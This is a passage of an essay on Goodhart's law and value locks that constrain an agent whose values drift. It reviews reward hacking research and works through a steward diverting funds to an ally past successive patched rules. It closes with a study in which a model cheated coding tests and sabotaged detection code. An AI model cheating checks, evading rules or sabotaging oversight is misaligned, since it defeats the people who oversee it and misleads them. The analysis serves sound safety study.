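Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. A drifted steward might ask its ally to count the soup, the bread and the tea as three meals. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that such an agent can choose how it selects after learning the regulator's metric. If 40 kitchens apply for money and the steward forwards only the applications with inflated counts, the program will pick the highest of those, as the steward intended.

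Experiments have been slower to cover the adversarial case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when language models optimise an imperfect score, but states that it probably does not capture this case, because its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. It warns that its results might not hold for more capable models.

### How much of a high score is real

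We can calculate the size of the effect for regressional Goodhart. Let V be the true value of a payment and X the error in measuring it. Assume that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ²(V) and σ²(X). The proxy is P = V + X, and we want the expected value of V when P = p.

Write V as bP + R, and choose b so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with P. Because V and X are independent, the covariance of V and P is just σ²(V), so

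Cov(R, P) = σ²(V) − b(σ²(V) + σ²(X)) = 0

and therefore b = σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)). With normal distributions, R is then independent of P, and its mean is zero whatever P turns out to be. This gives

E[V | P = p] = p · σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X))

If the variances are equal and p = 4, the expected value is 2 and the expected error is 2. A score of 10 would overstate the expected value by 5. The gap grows with the score, but a higher score still indicates a higher value, and anyone who knows the variances can correct for the error. *Embedded Agency* therefore says this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart to beat.

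The correction is less comforting if errors depend on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a preprint, allow a covariance c between the two. They find that above a high threshold the expected value is roughly the threshold times

(σ²(V) + c) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X) + 2c)

They assume that the value varies more than the error, which guarantees that this fraction is positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If the value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and c = −1.5 because the kitchens that feed the fewest people exaggerate the most, the fraction is −0.25. A kitchen with a score of 4 then has an expected value of −1, worse than the average kitchen.

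Normally distributed errors are also rarely enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting cases where value plus an independent error exceeds a threshold. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected cases grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average eventually falls back to the average of all cases, so selection achieves nothing. The paper calls this second result catastrophic Goodhart.

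Suppose the value of payments has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reports are exact except that one in 1,000 contains a typing slip that adds 100. If payments need a reported value above 2 to pass, about 2.4% pass, and their average true value is about 2.3. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers that average to only 0.13, because hardly any correctly reported payments pass and 97% of those that do pass are slips.

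Most of Kwa and colleagues' paper is about language models, which developers often train to earn a high score while penalising them for departing far from their original behaviour. If scores are heavy-tailed under the original behaviour, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy earns an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to that behaviour. Such a policy acts almost exactly as before, but very occasionally does something with an enormous score. A value lock that only compared the steward's overall pattern of payments with its old one would have a similar weakness, because one ruinous payment in a thousand would barely alter the pattern. The crude limit of 10,000 per payment helps here because it bounds the damage any single payment can do.

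Kwa and colleagues also examined two open models that score text, using tens of thousands of samples. Most of the evidence suggested that the scores had light tails. The researchers caution that future scores may differ, and that their more reassuring theorems require an independence that seems not to hold in practice.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), another preprint, likewise attributes the difference between useless and harmful over-optimisation to the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a preprint that reviews such results, concludes that the outcome depends mainly on how thick the error's tail is relative to the value's, though this has been proved only for specific families of distributions. Dependence between error and value can also overturn this pattern. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors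 tend to accompany low values, and the expected value of the selected cases falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

This gives a lock's designer a reason to care about what kind of number the device receives. Kitchen staff can type in any meal count, so one false report can be wrong by any amount. The weight of flour that a van delivers is also a proxy for meals, but the van's capacity limits how far that number can be inflated.

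### Attributes that the rule leaves out

A proxy can differ from a value by omission as well as by error. An incompletely specified rule may measure some things perfectly and leave out others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving the world as measured by that objective. Limited resources force it to make trade-offs.

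"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. A robot runs the site with an objective that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the robot moves resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, even though the robot's objective has improved the whole time.

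Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little further to increase one that the objective includes. The minimum may still be tolerable.

A second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. If the condition doesn't hold, there is some incomplete objective for which this doesn't happen. Diminishing returns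 are enough to satisfy the condition in a simple class of cases. In these cases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, each extra unit of an attribute has at least some minimum cost, and its benefit relative to that cost shrinks towards zero.

True reward also rises at first and then falls in other models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint, proves that for a broad family of optimisation methods, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation strengthens. An early improvement is therefore poor evidence that more optimisation will help.

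Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute fixed while it improves the rest. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast. Neither remedy suits a value lock. The device would have to measure attributes that nobody listed in order to hold them fixed. Revising the objective requires somebody who still has the original values, and a steward whose values have drifted no longer does.

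The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, applies their model to AI agents. It argues that as an agent gains tools, evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of checks. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. The argument assumes that new combinations keep adding new aspects of quality to evaluate. Some checks don't have this problem. For example, a limit on total spending applies to every combination.

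### Proxies that never point the wrong way

A designer might accept an incomplete proxy if it never preferred the worse of two options. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

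They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply decides which rooms to clean.

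This changes if the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen with one that cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first robot is worth 2 to the owner and scores 1 by the proxy. The second is worth only 1.2 but also scores 1.2, so it ranks higher by the proxy.

If a proxy reward and the true reward never disagree about which of two policies is better, and neither is constant, then they rank all policies identically. Some policy is best by both rewards, and another is worst by both. An agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy, one such mixture equals it in true reward and one equals it in proxy reward. Suppose these mixtures had different values of λ, say 0.4 for the true reward and 0.6 for the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 would then be better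 than the policy by true reward but worse by the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never disagree. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, and since a higher λ means a higher reward by both measures, both rank the policies in the same order.

This short argument covers agents that can pick one policy at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents whose behaviour depends only on their current state. The result still holds when only policies that score almost as well as possible are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, they find that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 preprint, adds a condition they had missed: the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes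 each action in each state. Neither result gives a designer a way to find such a proxy without already knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misorders only two policies that nobody would adopt, and hackability doesn't mean that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder standard. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts it as hackable only if optimising it gives worse results than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a preprint, proves that a repaired proxy can be unhackable by this standard. Designers can therefore hope to improve on the status quo even without a perfect proxy.

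Optimisation can still go wrong when an agent's values are correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a mistaken model of how the world responds to actions can also reverse the order of two policies, even when the rewards are right. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. A steward that still cared about the hungry might plan very carefully from a wrong forecast and do worse than if it had planned less. The preprint does derive a limited horizon within which an agent can keep its planning errors small.

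In the preprint *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider extremely capable agents with fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. The grid runs as before if the agent does nothing, and reviewers will probably reject random changes. Only a very competent agent could score well on outages and tests while wrecking everything else.

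Their conditions assume a world in which optimising an arbitrary objective is far worse than doing nothing in particular. Within that model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and gives valuable results. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that designers who optimise rewards at all must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A lock is one way to limit the available policies.

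### Optimising within a lock

Most of these results concern an agent that maximises a proxy, whereas nobody maximises a lock. The program at the bank sets a condition, and the steward pursues its own aims among the payments that satisfy it:

choose a to maximise U(a), subject to M(a) ≥ c

This removes one danger. An agent whose objective was the number of reported meals would keep going until it reached 2,000 cups of broth, but a steward under the meal rule has no reason to go beyond 250.

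A drifted steward also has no reason to provide more than 250 real meals. If North could serve 300 meals with each payment, the steward could arrange for it to serve 250 and pass the remaining sixth of the money, about 1,667, to the steward's ally. If half-sized portions still count as meals, 250 of them cost about 4,167, which leaves 5,833 for the ally. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the attributes that the objective mentions at least increase. Under a lock, an agent whose aims compete for the same resources pushes even the measured attribute down to the threshold, and the unmeasured ones down to their minimum.

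Against such an agent, the early steward can count only on the worst permitted outcome:

min V(a), over all actions a with M(a) ≥ c

Here that is 250 half portions, if nobody can make them smaller or falsify the count. An agent that took random permitted actions would usually do better. Kwa and colleagues suggest that their threshold model could describe such an agent, so its average results would depend on the tails of the error distribution. A steward with an unrelated new passion, such as funding kitchens with blue doors, might also do about as well as the random agent. The damage depends on how far the new aims conflict with the old ones and on how thoroughly the steward searches.

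### The nearest unblocked strategy

A designer who notices a harmful action will naturally want to add a rule against it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that if a rule blocks the action an agent considers best, the agent's next-best action may be a very similar one that the rule doesn't cover.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It helps with chores until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover. After further patches, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and later running an advertising campaign for it. Each plan resembles the last because whatever makes one plan attractive usually makes similar plans attractive too.

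Arbital gives three preconditions for this:

1. The agent searches for actions that meet some criterion, so when a rule blocks one action, the search can find a similar one that still meets it.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of describing all the similar actions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose.
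3. The agent has no exact definition of what the rule-maker values there. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to patch it endlessly against bad moves.

A steward that wants to enrich its ally meets all three. Suppose the early steward appointed a trustee who can add rules to the program but can't replace the steward. Under the original lock, the steward pays its ally's charity 10,000 a week. Three other charities on the list are willing to cooperate.

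| Rule that the trustee adds | What the steward does next | Ally's gain in a year | Left for the hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pays the ally's charity every week | 520,000 | Almost nothing |
| No charity may receive more than 10,000 in four weeks | Pays each of the four charities 13 times, and the other three pass 8,000 of each payment to the ally | 442,000 | 78,000 |
| No charity may give money to another organisation | The three charities spend the 8,000 on food from the ally's company at twice the market price | 286,000 | 234,000 |
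| No charity may pay more than the market price for food | The three charities rent the ally's empty hall for 5,000 out of each payment | 325,000 | 195,000 |

In the second row, for example, the ally's charity receives 13 × 10,000 = 130,000 directly, and the other three pass on 39 × 8,000 = 312,000. The patches help, since much more money feeds people than at the start. But the outcome is worse after the third patch than after the second, because the steward finds a more profitable scheme while looking for a replacement. After all three patches, the ally still gets five eighths of the original amount.

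The trustee could save 130,000 at once by striking the ally's charity off the list, but would first have to find out who the ally is and what the steward is doing. That takes more judgement than any of the three rules requires.

People also respond to rules this way. Arbital notes that when a law bans a profitable practice, those who expect to get away with obeying only its letter often adopt a close variant of it. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did something similar in the early 1980s, when he used it to design fleets for a naval war game. It found an advantage in swapping damaged warships with fuel ships in the rear. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow such swaps. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so as not to slow the fleet.

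### Christiano's reply

In a comment on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found its concerns basically sensible but drew a different lesson from them. In his view, a system that maximises an explicit goal, with penalties for a few bad solutions, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so reasonable people are unlikely to build one. The difficulty counts against that whole approach, and achieving something you can't define explicitly requires a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

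According to the article, the remaining disagreement was probably about whether advanced agents will search for a maximum over a rich space of options. Christiano favoured agents that act as their overseers would approve, and the article predicted that those would probably end up doing such a search too, once somebody worked out the details.

Christiano's reply is strong advice for designing an agent from scratch. It helps the early steward less, because a value lock is meant for an agent that has already acquired the wrong aims. The early steward may choose its own design carefully, but it can't assume that its drifted successor won't search for loopholes, and it would have little need for a lock if it could.

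### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends restricting AI systems to conservative categories of approved actions, rather than allowing every action that isn't on a list of forbidden ones. A list of approved actions blocks anything its author didn't think of, which a list of forbidden actions would permit.

Suppose 50 new organisations open in the town each year, and the ally secretly controls five of them. After four years, a program that pays anyone not on a list of banned payees can pay 20 new organisations that the ally controls. A program that pays only those on a fixed list of approved payees can't pay any of these 20, but it also can't pay the 180 honest new ones. The approved list is usually still the better choice when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

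An approved list controls only the kind of thing it lists. The steward's lock already had a list of approved payees, which included the ally's charity, but it didn't control how the charities spent the money, so the trustee ended up forbidding one use after another. The trustee could instead have listed permitted uses, such as flour, beans and vegetables from five named suppliers and rent for premises that the charities already occupied. That would have blocked the food company and the hall without anyone having to foresee them. It would also have stopped a kitchen from replacing a broken oven, and one of the five suppliers could still have delivered rotten vegetables or sold its business to the ally. Listing what is allowed narrows the options a steward can search, but seldom leaves only good ones, because each approved item has details that the list doesn't control.

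### An opponent that wrote the rules

Burglars try to break into bank safes from the start, so safe makers can learn from each attempt, whether it fails or succeeds. A value lock is barely tested while the steward's values hold, because the steward would make good payments without it. The first serious test comes when those values drift, and the steward that designed the lock is then the one trying to get around it.

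The drifted steward remembers which kitchens its earlier self visited before signing the list, which it added in a hurry, which dangers it considered, and which it dismissed as unlikely. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the adversary has an advantage because it learns the regulator's metric before choosing its own. Here the adversary also remembers why the regulator chose that metric. If it has kept its skills, it can search for weaknesses at least as well as the early steward did, and it has years to do so.

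The quiet period also gives misleading evidence. Suppose that in the first five years the steward submits 500 payments and the program refuses ten. The steward's values haven't changed, so most of the ten are probably good payments, such as one to a baker after a flood. The lock's only visible effect so far has been harm. A sensible steward might conclude that the rules are too tight and relax them, if it still has the power to do so. But the record doesn't show how well the rules will constrain a steward whose values have drifted, because no such steward has tested them yet.

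Knowing the rules helps the opponent only where an action can satisfy them without serving their purpose. A steward that knows everything about the limit of 10,000 still can't send 20,000 to one payee, just as a thief who understands how a signature scheme works still can't sign without the key. But its knowledge does help it find the payment of 10,000 that will do the hungry the least good. The early steward could keep some of this knowledge from its successor by asking somebody else to choose part of the rules and never tell it what they are. This protection would weaken over time, since each refusal would reveal something about the hidden rules.

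### Drift with no intention to evade

An agent can end up in a gap between a rule and its purpose without looking for one. Manheim and Garrabrant mention in a footnote that selection can work as it does in evolution, with each new set of states descending from those that passed before. A steward's habits can change in the same way. It tries small variations for convenience, drops those that the program refuses and keeps many of the rest. Its only correction comes from the program's refusals, which cover only payees and amounts.

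Suppose the early steward followed ten good practices that the program doesn't check, such as visiting kitchens unannounced and asking diners about the food. Each practice has a 1% chance of lapsing each month, and nobody revives one that has lapsed. After five years, the chance that a given practice has survived is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so four or five of the ten have probably lapsed. The checks on payees and amounts still work as well as they did on the first day. The steward now cares less about the hungry, though it never decided to and may not have noticed the change.

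The mix of kitchens can also change. A kitchen that waters down its soup a little spends less to reach 250 meals and has money left for a second site, while a more generous kitchen struggles and closes. After some years, most of the payments may go to kitchens that water down their soup, even though no kitchen has changed its recipe.

An agent may also come to value something it once wanted only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a preprint, gives an example in which even a slight confusion of this kind makes an agent do much worse at its real goal. The agent gets a large reward for reaching that goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If its reward function also gives a small reward for a stage on the way to the goal, the agent earns more on average by staying at that stage forever. Similarly, a steward that came to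 value its meetings with kitchen directors for their own sake could spend its days planning excellent payments and make very few of them, and the program would not stop it.

Undirected drift will usually do less damage than a deliberate search, because a steward that drifts among permitted payments is unlikely to keep choosing the worst ones. A drifting steward also has no reason to hide what it is doing. If a diner complains that the soup has got thinner, a steward that has merely become careless may taste it.

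## Whether constraints on action change the values behind it

What a steward does every week can make it careless, but it might also make it care more. Suppose the bank's program allows payments only to working kitchens. After ten years of choosing among them, the steward has met the cooks and heard where people went hungry, and it may care about people it would otherwise have forgotten. The program would then have affected the steward's values as well as protecting a proxy, and it would be too simple to say that such a device constrains conduct but leaves values alone.

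### Locke and Proast on force and belief

The best-known argument that force can't change beliefs is about religion. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that saving souls is not a ruler's business, because a ruler's power "consists only in outward force" and true religion requires inward persuasion. Nobody can believe something merely because a ruler orders it. A fine may make a dissenter attend the parish church, but it won't change what he believes.

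Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690). He reduced Locke's case to five steps:

1. There is only one true religion.
2. It saves only those who believe it to be true.
3. Reason and argument produce this belief, and force does not.
4. Force is therefore useless for promoting true religion.
5. Nobody therefore has a right to use force for that purpose.

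Proast accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Force can't convince anyone, he wrote, but it can work "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He thought most people needed this pressure. They take their religion from their upbringing, from someone they admire or from worldly advantage, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and study only their own side. In his view, a penalty makes them uncomfortable enough to ask whether their religion is worth the trouble, and they can then be persuaded by the arguments.

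As a claim about psychology, this seems right. Many people have come to love a subject that school made them study. But Proast also opposed maiming, starving and killing dissenters, partly because he thought such cruelty usually convinces victims and spectators that a religion which needs it must be false. So on his own account, penalties can move belief either way. He declined to say exactly how much force is right, beyond what ordinarily gets people of common sense to weigh the matter carefully, and he gave no way to measure that amount.

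Proast's *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691) reports Locke's suggestion that service "at a distance" was what others would call service by accident. Locke's later reply, in *A third letter for toleration*, is a stronger objection to trying to change values with a device. He notes that the penalties end once a dissenter conforms to the national church, and says that professing a religion in words is the easiest thing in the world, while subduing the heart is the hardest. Proast wanted penalties to make people think, but an official can check only whether they attend. A dissenter can therefore escape the fine by attending without thinking, but not by thinking hard for a year and still disagreeing.

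The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing" in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron takes Locke's main point to be that persecution is irrational from the persecutor's point of view, because force acts on the will and people can't change their beliefs at will. The argument doesn't apply to a ruler who persecutes for another purpose, such as keeping the peace. Waldron also agrees with Proast that force may change beliefs indirectly.

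Scholars still disagree about whether this is fair to Locke. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, says Waldron is badly wrong to present Locke as identifying with the persecutors' interests. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* argues that the claim about force and belief plays only a supporting role in Locke's theory. Toleration may well have better defences, but this claim is the part that matters for a value lock, and it is false unless qualified.

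Some of Locke's defenders redefine the persecutor's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Susan Mendus's suggestion that a brainwashed person might sincerely state a belief that still doesn't count as genuine, and Richard Vernon's view that we want to hold right beliefs for the right reasons. Similarly, if fear of the lock had left its successor unable to think about anything but soup, an early steward might not accept that fixation as the concern for the hungry it wanted to preserve.

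### Learning to care by practice

Proast's penalties work by changing what people attend to. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that action shapes character more directly. He says people become just by acting justly and brave by acting bravely, as they become builders by building. He adds that lawmakers make citizens good by training their habits. By this reasoning, a steward that makes generous payments every Monday might become generous.

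Aristotle considers the objection that people can't become just by doing just acts, because anyone who does such acts must already be just. He answers that a person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or from a teacher's dictation, without knowing grammar. To act as a just person does, someone must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and choose it from a firm and settled character. The program at the bank is like the teacher, who can make sure the sentence is correct whether or not the pupil learns grammar from writing it.

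What the pupil learns depends on what he practises. Aristotle observes that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre players. A steward that cares about the hungry gets better at choosing kitchens by comparing them every Monday, while one loyal to its ally gets better at finding approved payments that help the ally. Both could leave the same trace for years while forming opposite habits. Aristotle's test of character is whether someone enjoys acting well or resents it, which the bank's records don't show.

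### Ignition interlocks

Philosophers can show that constraints might change values, but it takes experiments to find out how often they do. Alcohol ignition interlocks come close to a direct test because they are mechanical enforcers. The driver blows into a breathalyser wired to the car's ignition, and the engine won't start if the sample contains too much alcohol. Courts and licensing authorities mostly impose the device on people convicted of drunk driving, so these drivers haven't chosen it to protect their own values.

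Engineers have had to close several gaps between what an ignition interlock tests and what it is meant to prevent. Newer devices require the driver to hum while blowing, which takes training, so an untrained friend can't easily supply the breath. They also detect air that someone has filtered to remove the alcohol, and they repeat the test while the engine is running. Drivers can still avoid the test by borrowing a car that has no interlock.

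Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. Most compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers who had suspended licences. The figures below give the interlock group's risk of another arrest for drunk driving divided by the suspended group's, so 1 means no difference.

| Evidence | With the interlock in the car | After its removal |
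|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial in Maryland | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Median of nine non-randomised studies | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| New Mexico, first offenders | 0.39 | 0.82 |

In the Maryland trial, 17 of the 698 people assigned to the interlock programme reoffended (2.4%), against 46 of 689 in the control group (6.7%), according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*. The groups differed even though about a third of those assigned to the programme never had the device installed. The figure of 1.33 after removal is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 2.46, which is compatible with a modest lasting benefit or considerable harm.

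The other studies could be biased because drivers who get an interlock tend to differ from those who don't. In several studies, those with interlocks were older or had higher incomes. Elder and colleagues think this bias is small compared with the effect. The randomised trial gave a similar result, and the interlock group's rate of re-arrest rose sharply after the devices were removed. However, *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of reviews, rates Elder and colleagues' review at high risk of bias and calls interlocks only "possibly beneficial".

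Studies also disagree about whether interlocks keep reducing drink driving after they are removed. An earlier review, *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, found no evidence that they do, but the New Zealand ministry mentions two later studies that found some. On balance, most of the benefit seems to end when the device comes out.

*Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 7,433 offenders with alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. In their first three months, 54% had at least one lockout, compared with 22% in the last three months of a two-year term. This drop alone doesn't show that the drivers were reforming. They had apparently learned when not to try the ignition, and the paper cites other research in which drivers adapted in this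 way without a significant reduction in how much they drank or drove, and in which reoffending returned to its earlier level after the interlock was removed.

The drivers' values may still have changed. A driver might have come to detest drunk driving and still be unable to resist it once the device was gone, like Frankfurt's addict who hates his addiction. Re-arrest is also only a proxy for drunk driving, as Elder and colleagues acknowledge, because the police miss many offences. The studies show that a device can control an action for years without much effect on later conduct.

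### Adding treatment to the device

In 2008 Florida began ordering treatment for drivers who repeatedly failed their interlock tests. Two lockouts within four hours counted as one violation, and three violations led to a treatment order. A counsellor then drew up an individual plan, which usually lasted 8 to 12 weeks. The counsellor had to certify that the driver had completed it before the interlock could come out.

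Voas and colleagues compared 640 repeat offenders whom the state had ordered into treatment with 806 similar offenders who had one or two violations and received no such order. They followed each driver for 12 to 48 months after the interlock was removed. The treatment group's rate of reoffending was 32% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 49%). The result is encouraging, especially because the treated drivers had performed slightly worse while on the interlock.

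The study wasn't randomised, however. The comparison group included more people with at least three earlier offences (58% against 45%). The analysis adjusted for differences in prior record, but it couldn't adjust for anything missing from the state's files. Voas and colleagues also had no treatment records, so they could measure only the effect of ordering someone into treatment. And they had no group that received treatment without an interlock, so they couldn't tell whether the device made the counselling work better.

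If the benefit is real, the interlock and the counsellor contributed to it in different ways. The interlock kept drivers safe in the meantime and produced a log that showed who was struggling. The counsellor then listened to those drivers and decided what needed to change. Proast had a similar role in mind for penalties, which would bring people to an argument that somebody else had to make. A lock's refusals can also be useful in a way that a list of approved payments can't. If the lock refused ten requests from the steward to pay its ally's private account, a human trustee would have a good reason to talk to the steward.

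### Fines that increased lateness

A constraint can also have a lasting effect that nobody wanted. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After the first four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

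Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, while the other four centres showed no such change. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended four weeks later.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. The fine made it look like a service they could buy, and they still saw it as a service after the fine was removed. If this is right, a simple rule about arrival times weakened the consideration for teachers that had kept most parents punctual.

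"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation that involves no change in values. Parents may not have known what the centre would do if they were always late, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the penalty was mild, and they couldn't unlearn this when the centre withdrew it. We can't tell from arrival times which explanation is correct, and four weeks is too short to show that the effect was permanent. On either explanation, the fine changed the parents' values or beliefs in a way the centres hadn't intended.

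The steward's program could do similar damage. A conscientious steward might at first ask how little money each kitchen needs. After years under a limit of 10,000, it might come to consider any payment below that proper because the program approves it. The early steward installed the program so that the limit would hold even if its values drifted, but the program would then have encouraged that drift.

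### Deposits that helped people stop smoking

The closest of these human cases to a value lock is a contract that smokers chose for themselves. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. Customers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and all of it went to charity if they failed.

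The study randomly assigned 2,000 smokers to an offer of this account, a set of cards with pictures of the harm smoking does, or a control group. Only 11% of those offered the account signed the contract, but the offered group as a whole was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the pass rate among those who signed by about 27 percentage points (0.03 / 0.11 ≈ 0.27).

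The urine test detects only recent smoking, so a customer who knew the date could have stopped shortly before it and started again afterwards. The researchers therefore returned with a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposit was at stake, and found an effect about the same size as in the earlier test. The change in conduct outlasted the deposit by at least six months, whereas the effect of the interlocks mostly disappeared once they were removed.

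The contract needn't have changed anybody's values to achieve this. People who risk their savings on giving up smoking presumably already want to quit. The deposit may have helped them through the worst of the craving, after which they could act on the value they had held all along. This is a good result for the smoker, but as with Ulysses, it depends on the old values still being there when the constraint ends.

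These studies measure what people do later, so they can't settle whether constraints change values. Someone who keeps acting differently may have acquired a new value, a habit or a different belief about the consequences, or may have lost a craving. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people about their reasons and observe them in situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. If the Haifa parents who arrived late had stopped caring about the teachers' time, for example, they might also have become less willing to help the teachers in other ways.

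### Locks on finished agents and checks used in training

For an AI system, the effect of a check depends heavily on when its developers apply it. Suppose a language model with weights θ produces an output y in response to a task x, and a program gives the output a score r. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the developers then change the weights by

θ_new = θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

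where π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y, the gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, b is a typical score, and α sets the size of the step. If y scores better than usual, the model becomes more likely to produce it again. A lock on a finished model uses the score only to allow or block y, and leaves θ as it was.

A check used in training therefore shapes the agent, and Proast and Aristotle have a much stronger case there than with a bank's program. But the formula doesn't include why the model produced y. Suppose a steward in training sometimes picks the kitchen that feeds the most people and sometimes picks one that inflates its reports. If both choices pass the check, training strengthens whatever led to each. The resulting steward may care about meals, reports or passing checks.

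Sometimes the change goes well beyond the conduct that earned the reward. In the preprint *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the AI company Anthropic where such cheating was possible. For example, the model could end the program early with a signal that the testing software recorded as success. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made its chat answers look good, but much of the bad behaviour remained in tasks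 where it acted as an agent.

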